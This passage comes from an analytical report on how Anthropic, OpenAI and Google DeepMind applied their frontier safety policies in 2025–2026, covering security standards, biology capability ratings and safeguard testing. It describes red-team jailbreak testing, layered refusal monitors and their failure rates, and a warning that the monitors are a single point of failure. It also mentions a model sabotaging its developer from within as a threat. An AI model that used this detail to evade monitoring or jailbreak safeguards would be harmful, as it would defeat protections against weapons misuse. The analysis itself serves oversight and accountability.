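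When Lovely asked what such a commitment was worth, the spokesperson disputed that the policy "can be updated at any time" and cited the approval process, in which the Board decides after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Lovely doubted that this was a strong check. TIME had reported in 2024 that the Trust would appoint three of Anthropic's five directors by November 2024, but in May 2025 the company's website listed only four directors.

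Dropping the promise had a practical drawback. A company that writes its requirements early does so before it knows which of them will delay a product, whereas after March 2025 Anthropic could write the ASL-4 safeguards while building the models that might need them. Anthropic later stopped listing controls for future levels altogether, explaining in an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it had found such lists too rigid. It now uses ASLs only to describe protections it already has.

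### Which insiders the security standard covers

The ASL-3 Security Standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal model weights. Both versions of the policy cover theft by employees, but a footnote limits which employees this includes.

In version 2.1, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2, it promised controls against "basic insider risk" and excluded all "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders". It defined a sophisticated insider as anyone who has standing access to "systems that process model weights" or can request temporary access to them.

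"Sophisticated" here refers to an employee's access rather than skill. Under version 2.1, Anthropic had to guard against "most insider risk", including, for example, an engineer who works with the weights every day and copies them for a criminal gang. Version 2.2 no longer required Anthropic to guard against that engineer, even if the theft was clumsy, but it still required protection against theft by a sales representative with no such access.

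The new definitions also overlap. A basic insider is someone who does not have access, while sophisticated insiders include anyone who can request it. An employee who can request access but does not yet have it fits both definitions. This could be a large group, because Anthropic had been planning since 2024 to replace standing access to the weights with temporary permission.

Anthropic called the edit "a minor revision" and explained it in the changelog. For weapons, its main concern was that many people might gain access to a model without effective safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. The few employees able to steal the weights therefore made little difference to the risk. For AI research, the main threat was that a model would sabotage the company from within, which could happen without anyone stealing the model.

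Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, drew attention to the edit the day after the launch and disputed both reasons. He argued that thieves might want a valuable model for reasons unrelated to weapons, but the stolen weights could then spread widely, and people would find better ways to get dangerous help from them. He also argued that a model able to replace an entry-level researcher could speed up AI development at a less careful company that stole it. He added that ASL-3 security has to be sufficient for every model up to the next threshold, including ones far more capable than Opus 4.

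The edit may also have weakened protection against outsiders. Anthropic still had to resist organised cybercriminals, and Greenblatt pointed out that such groups typically break into an employee's account and use that person's access. It seems unlikely that a company could be highly protected against them if the employees with the most access could easily take the weights.

Anthropic's two-party authorisation for access to the weights applies to the employees the footnote excludes. After the edit, however, Anthropic no longer had to show that its controls would stop them.

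### Whether Anthropic had already fallen short

Greenblatt's more serious charge was that Anthropic might have been breaking its policy before changing it. The policy required ASL-3 security once Anthropic determined that it could not rule out needing it. Greenblatt asked why Anthropic would lower the standard days before the launch if the controls in place when it made that determination had met the old one.

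He also listed ways in which Anthropic could have complied throughout:

- It might have had temporary measures that met the old standard but were too costly to keep. For example, it could have deleted any copies of the weights outside secure storage until the new version took effect.
- A late security assessment, beyond what the standard required, might have found a weakness. Anthropic could then have used temporary measures until it changed the policy.
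- It might have reached its decision about Opus 4 only after 14 May, when the new standard already applied.

Greenblatt hoped the last explanation was wrong, because it would mean Anthropic had decided within eight days of the release. Deliberately delaying the tests until the standard was lower would be even worse.

Four dates would go a long way towards settling the question, and Anthropic does not appear to have published any of them.

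| Event | Date | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic determines that it cannot rule out the need for ASL-3 | Not public | The duty to apply ASL-3 security begins |
| The ASL-3 security controls come into operation | Not public | Shows whether they were ready when the duty began |
| The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve the security safeguards | Not public | Shows which version of the standard they applied |
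| The Board approves version 2.2 | Not public | Shows whether the Board could have known the finding on Opus 4 |
| Version 2.2 takes effect | 14 May 2025 | The narrower standard begins |
| Anthropic releases Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | Both decisions about the model are due by now |

Anthropic broke its policy if it made the determination before 14 May, its controls fell short of the old standard, and it had no interim measures that gave the same assurance. If it made the determination later, it complied, but only after relaxing the rule. To tell whether Anthropic broke its policy, an outsider would need all the dates and would also need to know how well the controls worked against employees with access to the weights.

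The timing suggests that the edit was connected to the launch, but Anthropic had not necessarily broken the old rule. Opus 4 was the first model for which the company's leaders had to formally determine that they had met the ASL-3 Standard, and the old footnote was vague about what "most insider risk" included. Before doing so, they might well have reread the footnote and decided that they could not, or did not want to, vouch that the company complied with it. They would then have had a reason to change the text whether or not it already bound the company.

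Greenblatt objected that the public had to take Anthropic's compliance on trust, and that this would matter far more with more dangerous models. He did not think weaker security for Opus 4 was very dangerous in itself, and he considered most other developers' policies worse.

### Whether data-centre staff count as insiders

The footnote caused another dispute in November 2025, this time about people who do not work for Anthropic. Claude runs in data centres belonging to Amazon and Google, and Anthropic had just announced that Microsoft would host it too. In *anthropic is probably not meeting its rsp security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Habryka argued that these arrangements probably violated the policy.

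The ASL-3 Standard's list of attackers includes corporate espionage teams. Habryka argued that if a senior executive at one of the three companies ordered such a team to steal Claude, the team could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines that hold the weights. He thought a competent team could then extract them, and cited a paper in which Anthropic itself had described hardware protections that most data centres still lacked. He estimated about a 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk within a year, but objected that Anthropic had promised to withstand this kind of attacker, however unlikely the attack.

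Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He could not discuss particular partners. According to Habryka, Clinton later added by email that the 14 May edit, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern.

Another Anthropic employee, posting as "Holden" (presumably Holden Karnofsky), also cited the edit and said that the scenario was outside the policy. He doubted that the cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners or that executives would approve this. He thought it natural to count people at partner companies as insiders if they had authorised access, and pointed to a definition from the US government's cybersecurity agency. Habryka replied that everyone he had consulted outside Anthropic took "insiders"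 to mean people who work at Anthropic. He estimated that the exclusion would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people on the broader reading, whereas he and others had assumed 50 to 100.

Holden then explained that by sophisticated insiders he meant people with authorised access to the weights themselves. The footnote describes a wider category, people with access to "systems that process model weights". Holden did not know why Anthropic had worded it that way, "even after asking around".

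His clarification narrowed the exclusion, so the standard covered more people. Anthropic would have to be highly protected against a technician who can reach the machines but has no permission to use the weights, for example. Holden's impression was that it was, but he stressed that the judgement was not his to make and that he did not know all the details of how the company had vetted its partners' controls.

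Much of the disagreement was then about whether cloud systems can keep out their own staff. Another commenter argued that well-run ones do. Amazon's Nitro hardware, for instance, gives no employee a way to read customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group had examined its design and found no gaps. Habryka answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of defeating such protections. The public cannot test which of them is right about the machines that run Claude.

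Habryka has the better case on the wording, because the footnote qualifies the phrase "internal employees" and the policy covers partners' data centres under a separate heading. But the policy left unintended ambiguities for Anthropic's own leaders to settle. Holden said he would push for clearer text in the next version. In version 3.4, the table of planned safeguards describes this part of the ASL-3 protections only as "a number of noteworthy security controls". This avoids the disputed term but gives outsiders less information about whom the controls should stop.

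### Outside review and admitted lapses

Anthropic had promised an annual third-party review of its procedures, which could have examined the events of May 2025. A reviewer with access to internal records could establish when the company decided that Opus 4 needed stronger security, who approved the safeguards, and when the Board and the Trust received the reports. The review would not judge whether the safeguards were good enough.

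Version 2.1 already contained this promise, so a first review should have been due by about spring 2026. It is unclear whether one took place. Anthropic's log of policy updates mentions no such review in its entries up to May 2026. On a separate transparency page, updated in July 2026, Anthropic describes several kinds of outside scrutiny, including tests of its models by government institutes and METR, and certification under ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI systems. None of these is a review of whether the company followed its own policy. Anthropic may have commissioned one privately, since it promised to commission a review but not to publish the result. It repeated the promise in version 3.4.

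Anthropic also has a policy on how staff can report suspected violations, and promises internal and external reviews of how well it complies with that policy. AIWI, which assesses companies' whistleblowing arrangements, welcomed the commitment but had no details of what Anthropic measures or how the reviews work.

The company has disclosed some lapses itself. In October 2024, after the policy's first year, Anthropic listed four cases in which it had not met the full letter of its requirements:

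- It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the provisional tasks for testing a model's autonomy without updating the policy, which an ambiguous rule might have required.
- It left basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as letting it reason step by step, out of some tests.
- In one area, it did not design its tests to establish the required sixfold safety margin between current models and the danger threshold.

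Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. The missing techniques were potentially the most serious of the four, because tests that don't bring out a model's full capabilities can make it look safer than it is. The company thought their absence probably hadn't affected its results much, and it began to track such gaps.

Anthropic disclosed these lapses in the same 2024 update that relaxed several of the rules concerned. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed safety margin, saying that nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence. Greenblatt suspected a similar sequence in May 2025, with Anthropic first falling short of a rule and then relaxing it. That time, however, Anthropic reported no shortfall. Its earlier disclosure of a three-day delay is some evidence that it would have disclosed a larger failure, but a late test is much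 less embarrassing than inadequate security for a model about to go on sale.

Anthropic had also promised to provide information periodically about possible violations, but its update log contains no further list of lapses after October 2024. Under the governance rules in version 3.4, Anthropic must promptly tell its Board about any substantiated violation that involves a material safety risk, and "may provide public notice" of it.

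## July 2025: OpenAI treats ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology

On 17 July 2025, eight weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent and treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry. It was the first OpenAI product with this rating, Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*. ChatGPT Agent is closely related to o3, the reasoning model OpenAI had released in April. It can operate a web browser, run code and draw on a user's files, so it can work through a long research task with little supervision.

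OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but had chosen to be cautious. Like Anthropic, OpenAI activated safeguards as a precaution, but it had more freedom not to, because its Safety Advisory Group could have found that the model fell short of High.

### What OpenAI had promised for a High model

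Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, a model has High capability in biology if it gives meaningful help that enables novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) to create known biological or chemical threats. It must enable them to do more than they could with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A model that helps experts develop a highly dangerous new threat falls under the Critical level.

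OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it deploys a High model. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said the new version set stronger requirements for what this phrase means in practice. The framework gives no maximum failure rate, however. For every plausible route to harm, OpenAI must support at least one of these claims:

- Users cannot get the dangerous help, because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks.
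- Monitoring will stop or catch malicious users before they do an unacceptable amount of harm.
- The people who have access will not misuse the model.

The framework suggests ways to measure each kind of protection, such as how long OpenAI takes to fix a known jailbreak and how many accounts a tester can open without detection. OpenAI describes these as illustrations and does not promise to use any particular one.

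The wording on security is firmer. OpenAI "will require" a list of practices for High models, including layered defences, strictly limited access to models, round-the-clock monitoring and independent audits. It also promises to publish occasional summaries of important security findings. But the list does not specify which attackers the controls must be able to stop, whereas Anthropic's ASL-3 Standard names several types.

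The Safety Advisory Group reviews two internal documents: a Capabilities Report on what the model can do and a Safeguards Report on how OpenAI will contain the risk. It can recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose changes. Its members serve one-year terms, and its chair has the final say within the group. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The Board oversees this through its Safety and Security Committee.

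### A warning four weeks before the launch

OpenAI announced on 18 June 2025 that it expected its coming models to reach High capability in biology. It wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that o3 was still below the threshold but already had early versions of the planned safeguards. The company had used this period to improve its automated systems and human review procedures, and the Board's committee had reviewed the approach.

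Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that some of o3's successors would probably reach the threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). He was more worried about novices reproducing threats familiar to experts than about entirely new threats. He said that detecting misuse required near perfection, and that neither 99 percent nor "one in 100,000 performance" would be enough. Human reviewers would have to quickly catch whatever the automated systems missed.

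Like Anthropic, OpenAI had therefore started building safeguards before it had a model it thought needed them. When the launch came a month later, outsiders could also judge it against the announcement.

### What the biological tests found

OpenAI ran its main tests on a "helpful-only" version of ChatGPT Agent, which it had trained to answer even unsafe requests. The model did about as well as o3 on most of these tests.

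| Test | ChatGPT Agent and o3 | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on five stages of creating a biological threat | Both above 20% at every stage | None given |
| 350 virology troubleshooting questions | Agent no better than earlier models | Both above the human average of 40% |
| 108 questions on correcting faulty laboratory protocols | Agent scored highest | Both below the median expert score of 42% |
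| Questions on hands-on knowledge that is hard to find in print | Both between 63% and 80% | Above the 80th-percentile expert, below the experts' consensus answers |

OpenAI does not give its indicative thresholds for these tests in the card, so readers see only how the model compares with experts.

The best evidence of a difference came from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation whose staff tested the helpful-only model by hand. They found it better than o3 on tasks that depended on finding and combining sources, and roughly as capable on other tasks. They thought its ability to find and combine sources gave it some qualitatively new capabilities that would be useful to an attacker. For instance, it was more accurate than o3 at identifying the most effective ways to cause harm with little effort. In a test of acquiring a pathogen, it also got past an error that had usually stopped earlier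 models, though it completed only part of the task.

This finding rests on a small number of questions. On ten very hard questions that required extensive literature searches, ChatGPT Agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong. This tested whether ChatGPT Agent could do something o3 could not, but it makes the gap look larger than it would on a random sample of questions. On 15 hard virology questions chosen in the same way, ChatGPT Agent did no better than o3. It scored below o3 in two other tests, apparently because a change to the product during testing made it answer after a single short step instead of doing extended research.

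OpenAI also asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with the helpful-only model. They rated it close to a subject matter expert on questions of knowledge and troubleshooting. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, in some cases compressing days of research into minutes. It was less reliable at carrying out tasks with software tools, and it made errors that could set back someone with some experience by months. The experts thought that a novice would still need laboratory skills and judgement, and they saw the real danger in a novice who was resourceful and persistent.

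Separately, specialists from Signature Science, a national security company, tested whether the model could help design new biological threats. They rated none of its attempts as a Critical risk.

### Why the model was High when o3 was not

These results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's decision in April to rate o3 below High. OpenAI (2025) wrote in the system card for o3 and o4-mini that several tests put its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known threats. But the Safety Advisory Group found that neither model had reached the threshold, so OpenAI did not have to produce a Safeguards Report.

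In April, o3 with web access scored 43 percent on the test on faulty protocols, just above the median expert, though OpenAI rated the model below High. OpenAI later removed more of the cases in which a model could have found the answers online, and o3's score fell. By July, ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI treated as High, had the top score on the test, but that score was below the median expert's.

OpenAI explained that its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and that a series of seemingly minor improvements could take a model across it. This is a sensible way to handle a gradual increase in risk, because a company that only compares each model with the last may never see a change large enough to act on. But it does not explain why OpenAI began treating its models as High capability with ChatGPT Agent rather than with o3.

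Web research and tool use may have made the new product meaningfully more dangerous, as SecureBio's findings suggest. Or OpenAI may have adopted the label when its safeguards were ready, and the two explanations could both be true. The framework allows the group to weigh all the evidence, so the different ratings do not show that OpenAI broke its rules. An outsider would need the group's reasoning on both models, and the scores it had treated as warnings, to tell how much each consideration mattered.

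Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, described the danger more strongly than the system card did. In a social media post reported by Nolan, he called the risk "very real". He said that models in 2024 may have offered only what a search engine could find, but that this was no longer true. He added that releasing ChatGPT Agent without its safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

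### The layers of protection

OpenAI and the experts it consulted expected an attacker would have to question the model persistently for weeks or months. The company prepared for novices trying to make known biological weapons, as the High threshold requires, and also for experts seeking help with known threats. It focused on preventing universal jailbreaks, as Anthropic had.

OpenAI divided biological content into three categories. The first is help with making weapons, which has almost no legitimate use. The second is high-risk "dual-use" help, such as detailed advice on modifying a virus, which could serve either a vaccine researcher or an attacker. The third is general scientific explanations, which pose little risk. OpenAI then trained the model to refuse all requests in the first category and to withhold detailed, actionable advice in the second.

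A two-stage monitor checks every conversation in case this training fails. A fast classifier first flags content about biology. A slower reasoning model then assigns the flagged content to one of the three categories and determines whether the user may see it. The monitor examines the user's messages, the model's use of outside tools and its final answers.

OpenAI also uses automated systems and human reviewers to find and ban people who seek help with biological weapons, and may report extreme cases to the police. A repair team fixes jailbreaks found through monitoring, social media or a bug bounty.

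OpenAI tested the first two layers separately.

| Layer | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Difficult prompts by attackers with PhDs relevant to biosafety | Safe response in 87.9% of cases |
| Training | Risky prompts resembling real use | Safe response in 96.9% of cases |
| Topic classifier | Samples representing ordinary traffic | Recognised 96.0% of biological content |
| Reasoning monitor | Jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version, and borderline cases | Caught 83.8% of dangerous content |

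The monitor had a high catch rate, but about 35 percent of the content it flagged in this test was acceptable. OpenAI said it preferred such false alarms to missed dangers.

### How much might get through

If the training and the reasoning monitor failed independently of each other, one could multiply their failure rates. Training failed on about 12 percent of the difficult prompts, and the monitor missed about 16 percent of the dangerous content in its own test:

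0.12 × 0.16 ≈ 0.02

About 2 percent of difficult requests would then produce a harmful answer that reached the user. Accounting for the topic classifier's errors raises the estimate to about 2.4 percent, because the reasoning monitor does not check biological content that the classifier fails to recognise. For the prompts resembling real use, the estimate is about 0.6 percent.

Even the lowest of these is far from Heidecke's "one in 100,000", although the comparison is not entirely fair. OpenAI chose the test prompts because they were difficult or risky, and most ordinary conversations have nothing to do with weapons.

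The calculated 2 percent failure rate is also unreliable, because the layers probably don't fail independently. A request that disguises its purpose well enough to get past the model may get past the monitor too. The published results are compatible with any failure rate from zero, if the monitor caught every prompt that defeated the training, to 12 percent, if it caught none of them.

The tests also used different prompts. OpenAI tested the monitor on jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, so the monitor may do better against more typical attacks. Its results don't show how well it would have handled the prompts that defeated the model's training. Measuring that would have required running the same prompts through the whole system, and OpenAI published no such result for ChatGPT Agent.

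An average failure rate is a poor measure of the danger. Suppose an attacker needs 30 harmful answers and each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success. The attacker would need about 1,500 attempts on average, which would give OpenAI many chances to notice and ban the account. But someone with a universal jailbreak might get all 30 answers in 30 attempts. A system whose failures are scattered at random could have the same average failure rate as one where a few techniques almost always work, but only the first would be reasonably safe.

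### How testers got past the defences

Direct attacks on the whole system are therefore more informative. OpenAI gave 16 experienced testers, all with PhDs relevant to biosafety, access to the product with early versions of its safeguards. They submitted 179 sets of conversations for review, and 16 exceeded the company's internal limits for biological risk. In each case, OpenAI either fixed the weakness or decided after a closer look that its policy allowed the content.

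The UK AI Security Institute started by testing o3 with an older set of safeguards. OpenAI gave it more help than a real attacker would have, by letting it see the monitors' reasoning and the text of OpenAI's policies. Over four rounds of attacks and repairs, the institute found seven universal attacks, which also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI fixed the flaws behind all seven and planned to give the institute the updated system for further testing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also had early access, but OpenAI did not report the center's findings.

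FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 40 hours over two weeks testing the system. It found three weaknesses that let attacks past some layers of protection but not all. It warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure. Still, it judged ChatGPT Agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

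The outside tests were valuable because they exposed serious weaknesses before the launch. But OpenAI's fixes for seven universal attacks do not show how long it would take to find an eighth. Anthropic had at least published an estimate of how often a jailbreak of its defences would be available.

OpenAI also ran a trial with novices, hiring people with STEM backgrounds but none in biology. Each took two one-hour quizzes on producing anthrax or the plant toxin abrin, one with ChatGPT Agent available and the other with only search engines and similar resources.

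| Quiz | Without ChatGPT Agent | With ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3% | 50.5% ± 7.9% |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4% | 36.9% ± 9.7% |

OpenAI designed the trial to detect a large effect, which it defined as 0.6 standard deviations, and found no sign of one. The trial could easily have missed a smaller effect. For abrin, the margins of error allow for anything from a loss of about 3 percentage points to a gain of about 15.

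These novices used a version with safeguards, unlike the participants in Anthropic's uplift trial for Claude Opus 4. The trial therefore measured how well the safeguards worked against novices and could not show whether the underlying model had reached the High threshold. OpenAI published no equivalent trial of the helpful-only version.

OpenAI also relied on the quizzes to argue that attackers were unlikely to gain much by collecting harmless-looking pieces of information over several sessions. A one-hour quiz is weak evidence for that because it barely tests the persistence that OpenAI considered the main threat.

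For two days, OpenAI sent the testers' conversations through its normal enforcement process. The system flagged every active tester for human review, and staff banned their accounts. Detection worked well, but the testers were attacking the system intensively. OpenAI said it had measures against people who return with new accounts but did not report how well those measures worked.

### What OpenAI disclosed

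OpenAI published its account of the tests and safeguards on launch day, as the framework required. The table uses the same labels as the one on Anthropic's launch.

| Provision in version 2 | Public record | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Publish tests, results and reasoning for the decision | Detailed results in all three risk categories and a short explanation of the High rating | Shown |
| Publish information on safeguards for a High model | Long summary of the Safeguards Report on misuse | Shown |
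| Safety Advisory Group reviews capabilities and safeguards | OpenAI gives its conclusions but not its deliberations | Asserted |
| Chief executive or delegate makes the final decision | No statement of who approved the launch | Not visible |
| Meet the High standard for security | General description of controls | Not visible |
| Summarise important security findings publicly | No audit results in the card | Not visible |

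*ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, by Nikki Teran, a biosecurity specialist at the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, praised the launch. Teran commended OpenAI for publishing a detailed system card, inviting outsiders to attack its defences, and taking precautions without definitive evidence of danger. She hoped other developers would do the same.

The record on misuse largely supports this praise. OpenAI explained which attackers it was preparing for, how each layer worked and where the weaknesses were. It acknowledged that someone might find a new universal jailbreak after launch. Teran also said the real test would be how the protections performed in practice. She asked how well they would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet the researchers it planned to give a less restricted version, and how quickly it could stop an attack.

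Her assessment does not cover the security of the model weights, for which the documentation is much weaker. OpenAI described its controls in one paragraph and added a sentence saying that it invests more in security as its models become more capable. It mentioned limits on access, controls on data leaving its systems, monitoring, and teams that look for intruders and disloyal employees, but did not say that these measures met the High standard.

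Most of that paragraph repeats, almost word for word, what OpenAI had written in June, when it said that none of its current models had reached High. Readers therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI added anything for ChatGPT Agent. The company may have strengthened its security long before it needed to, and the June text described preparations for High models. OpenAI also did not say whether the controls were in force during development, when they were due.

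This gap matters because none of the misuse safeguards would work if the weights were stolen. Some secrecy about security is reasonable, but OpenAI could have stated that it met its standard or named an auditor without helping thieves. Even then, compliance would have been hard to check because the standard is a list of broad practices.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI owed a report on the risk that the model itself might cause harm against its users' wishes. In a table on emerging risks, OpenAI lists such a report as a "potential response" whenever a model is High in any category, but its specific requirements for biology cover only misuse and security. OpenAI published no such report for ChatGPT Agent and did not explain whether it considered one necessary. It is plausible that only the biology requirements applied, but OpenAI should have addressed the question in the system card because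 the product acts on its users' behalf.

### How the High label spread

Three weeks later, OpenAI applied the High label to GPT-5's reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, but gave a different reason. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that the model "remains on the cusp" of High, the description OpenAI had used for o3 when it rated that model below the threshold. OpenAI said it was treating gpt-5-thinking as High mainly to be ready for more capable updates.

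SecureBio again found little difference from o3. On its virology test, gpt-5-thinking scored 41.4 percent and o3 scored 42.0 percent, while human experts averaged 22.6 percent on questions matched to their individual expertise. By August, OpenAI was therefore applying High safeguards to a model that SecureBio considered about as capable in biology as o3, which OpenAI had rated below High in April. This makes it more likely that readiness had also influenced the decision on ChatGPT Agent. The inconsistency is encouraging because OpenAI was applying stronger protections earlier than its stated threshold required, but it also makes the label weak evidence of what a model can do.

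GPT-5 was also the first model with the High biological label that OpenAI offered through its API, which other companies use to build products on its models. OpenAI can ban an individual ChatGPT user, but when someone uses another company's product through the API, OpenAI may see only that company. It therefore introduced an identifier that lets developers distinguish their users, but did not initially require it. If OpenAI saw repeated harmful requests, it would recommend the identifier and could cut off developers who refused.

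OpenAI later treated GPT-5.5 and GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a specialised model it tested on practical laboratory work, as High capability in biology. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 Instant became the first of its quick-answering Instant models to be treated this way. OpenAI also rated GPT-5.5 Instant High in cybersecurity.

The biological evidence for this last decision was mixed. On a test of correcting errors in unpublished laboratory protocols, GPT-5.5 Instant scored lower than the comparison models and below 36.4 percent, the score OpenAI uses as a sign that a model may have High capability. Ten months after ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI no longer treated the High rating in biology as a decision that needed explaining. Its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives a specific argument for the cybersecurity rating but none for the biological one.

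The card contains the kind of combined test that was missing for ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI tested three models on a set of hard artificial prompts, first without their automated monitors and then with them. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows the share of unsafe responses that the monitors stopped.

| Model | Safe with training alone | Safe with monitors added | Share of failures stopped by monitors |
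|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 89.4% | 97.4% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 81.3% | 94.9% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 48.1% | 92.3% | 85% |

Between 2.6 and 7.7 percent of these prompts still produced an unsafe response, more than the 2 percent suggested by multiplying ChatGPT Agent's separate failure rates. The prompts and systems were different, so the results cannot be used to correct ChatGPT Agent's figure, but they hint that the layers share some weaknesses. The monitors stopped a smaller share of failures from the two models with better training, which would make sense if prompts that defeat good training are also harder for monitors to recognise.

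GPT-5.5 Instant gave a safe response to fewer than half of the hard prompts on its own. OpenAI ran the combined test after noticing this decline, and released the model with monitors that compensated for most of it. FAR.AI had pointed out in 2025 that an attacker who defeats the monitoring may meet little further resistance, and this model is more exposed to that danger. The card's account of biological safeguards also mentions "security controls" but does not describe them.

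## 2025 and 2026: Google DeepMind reports early warnings

On 1 August 2025, two weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent as a High model, Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and said it could not rule out that the model had reached a weapons threshold. An earlier model from Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, had already set off a warning about cyberattacks. Google later concluded that neither model had reached a critical capability level (CCL), the level at which the main requirements of its Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) apply.

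### What an alert requires

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), the version in force that summer, required Google to draw up a response plan when a model reached the alert threshold below a CCL, and to have a corporate body approve the plan. The framework's examples of such bodies were Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. If the available safeguards were inadequate, the plan could include halting further development as well as deployment.

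Google set no deadline for the plan and did not promise to publish it or to delay a release until a council had approved the plan. It also did not promise to test every model before launch, saying only that it intended to test its most powerful models regularly. Google could therefore have released a model, learned afterwards that the model had reached an alert threshold, and still followed the framework.

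Once a model reached a CCL, Google needed an approved safety case before "general availability", which it defined as public release for production use without significant restrictions on users or uses. For the weapons and cyber CCLs, Google also recommended securing the model weights to level 2 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, partly because the poorly resourced attackers who would gain most from a model's help with weapons were unlikely to be able to steal it. Anthropic's ASL-3 Standard, by comparison, has to withstand criminal groups and corporate spies.

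Google added that its adoption of these protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro: a late card and a first alert

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had still not published one by 9 April, although a spokesperson had told them a week earlier that it was "forthcoming". The spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release, but did not answer a question about whether the British or American government institutes had tested it too.

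The delay did not violate the FSF, in which Google made no promise to publish a model card, but Google had made that promise elsewhere. At the White House in July 2023, it agreed to publish reports on major new models more powerful than the existing state of the art, including the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. It made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct and at the Seoul summit. Kevin Bankston, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Nolan and Kahn it was "particularly disappointing" that several large developers had failed in this way after volunteering the commitments.

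The wording that Nolan and Kahn quote sets no publication date, so Google could argue that a late report still kept its promise. But a report published weeks after a launch cannot help anyone decide whether the launch was wise. Google's model card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, was available by June.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also became the first Gemini model to reach an alert threshold, in this case the one for Cyber Uplift Level 1. Under version 2.0, a model reached that level if it could help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to cut their overall cost by a factor of ten or more, compared with the AI tools of 2024.

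Google's main test for this ability is a set of 48 "key skills" challenges, in which the model must break into a simulated computer system and retrieve hidden information. The challenges cover gathering information about a target, building attack tools, using existing tools, and avoiding detection. The 12 hard ones are meant to match the work of an experienced professional. In a later comparison, Google credited its Gemini 2.5 models with solving six of the 12.

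Google decided that the model had reached the alert threshold but not the CCL. Solving such challenges was still far from reaching the CCL. If an attack had seven stages of equal cost, a model that carried out six of them for free would only reduce the total cost to one seventh. Real attacks do not divide so evenly, but the example shows how a model could automate most of an attack and remain below the CCL.

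Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) says in one sentence that Google had put safeguards in place and was testing more often in response to the cyber alert. The card does not describe those safeguards or name the council that had approved the plan.

### Deep Think and the weapons alert

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think is a version of Gemini 2.5 that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel before it answers. Google gave it the full set of tests for dangerous capabilities because it differed so much from the Gemini 2.5 Pro models already tested. On Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of academic knowledge, Deep Think scored 34.8 percent, compared with 21.6 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

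The weapons tests started with multiple-choice questions from three outside benchmarks in biology and chemistry. Deep Think scored higher than every earlier Gemini model on all three. Google treats such knowledge as necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm, so low scores are more informative than high ones.

Specialists also set open-ended questions on biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Deep Think often gave more detailed answers than earlier models, and some answers were precise enough that an attacker might have been able to act on them, but it did not consistently help with every crucial step. Google had no open-ended questions of its own on chemical weapons and left that subject to outside testers.

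Google relied most on a third exercise, in which eight internal and seven external experts worked through specific attack scenarios as if they were attackers with few resources. Google then asked them how much the model would raise the chance of success and how much time it would save. The experts disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without the model, but judged that the model gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process. Google published no figures from this survey. Interim results from independent testers were more mixed. The testers found better planning and some actionable detail, but also errors that only an expert would notice.

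Google concluded from this evidence that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for CBRN Uplift Level 1. It wrote that it needed further study to determine whether Deep Think had reached the CCL itself, the point at which a model substantially helps an actor with few resources cause mass casualties. Deep Think counts as Google's first crossing because Google could not rule out that it had reached the CCL.

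Google launched the model with these safeguards:

- Interventions in the model and the surrounding system block dangerous answers, and limits on use slow down anyone trying to collect them.
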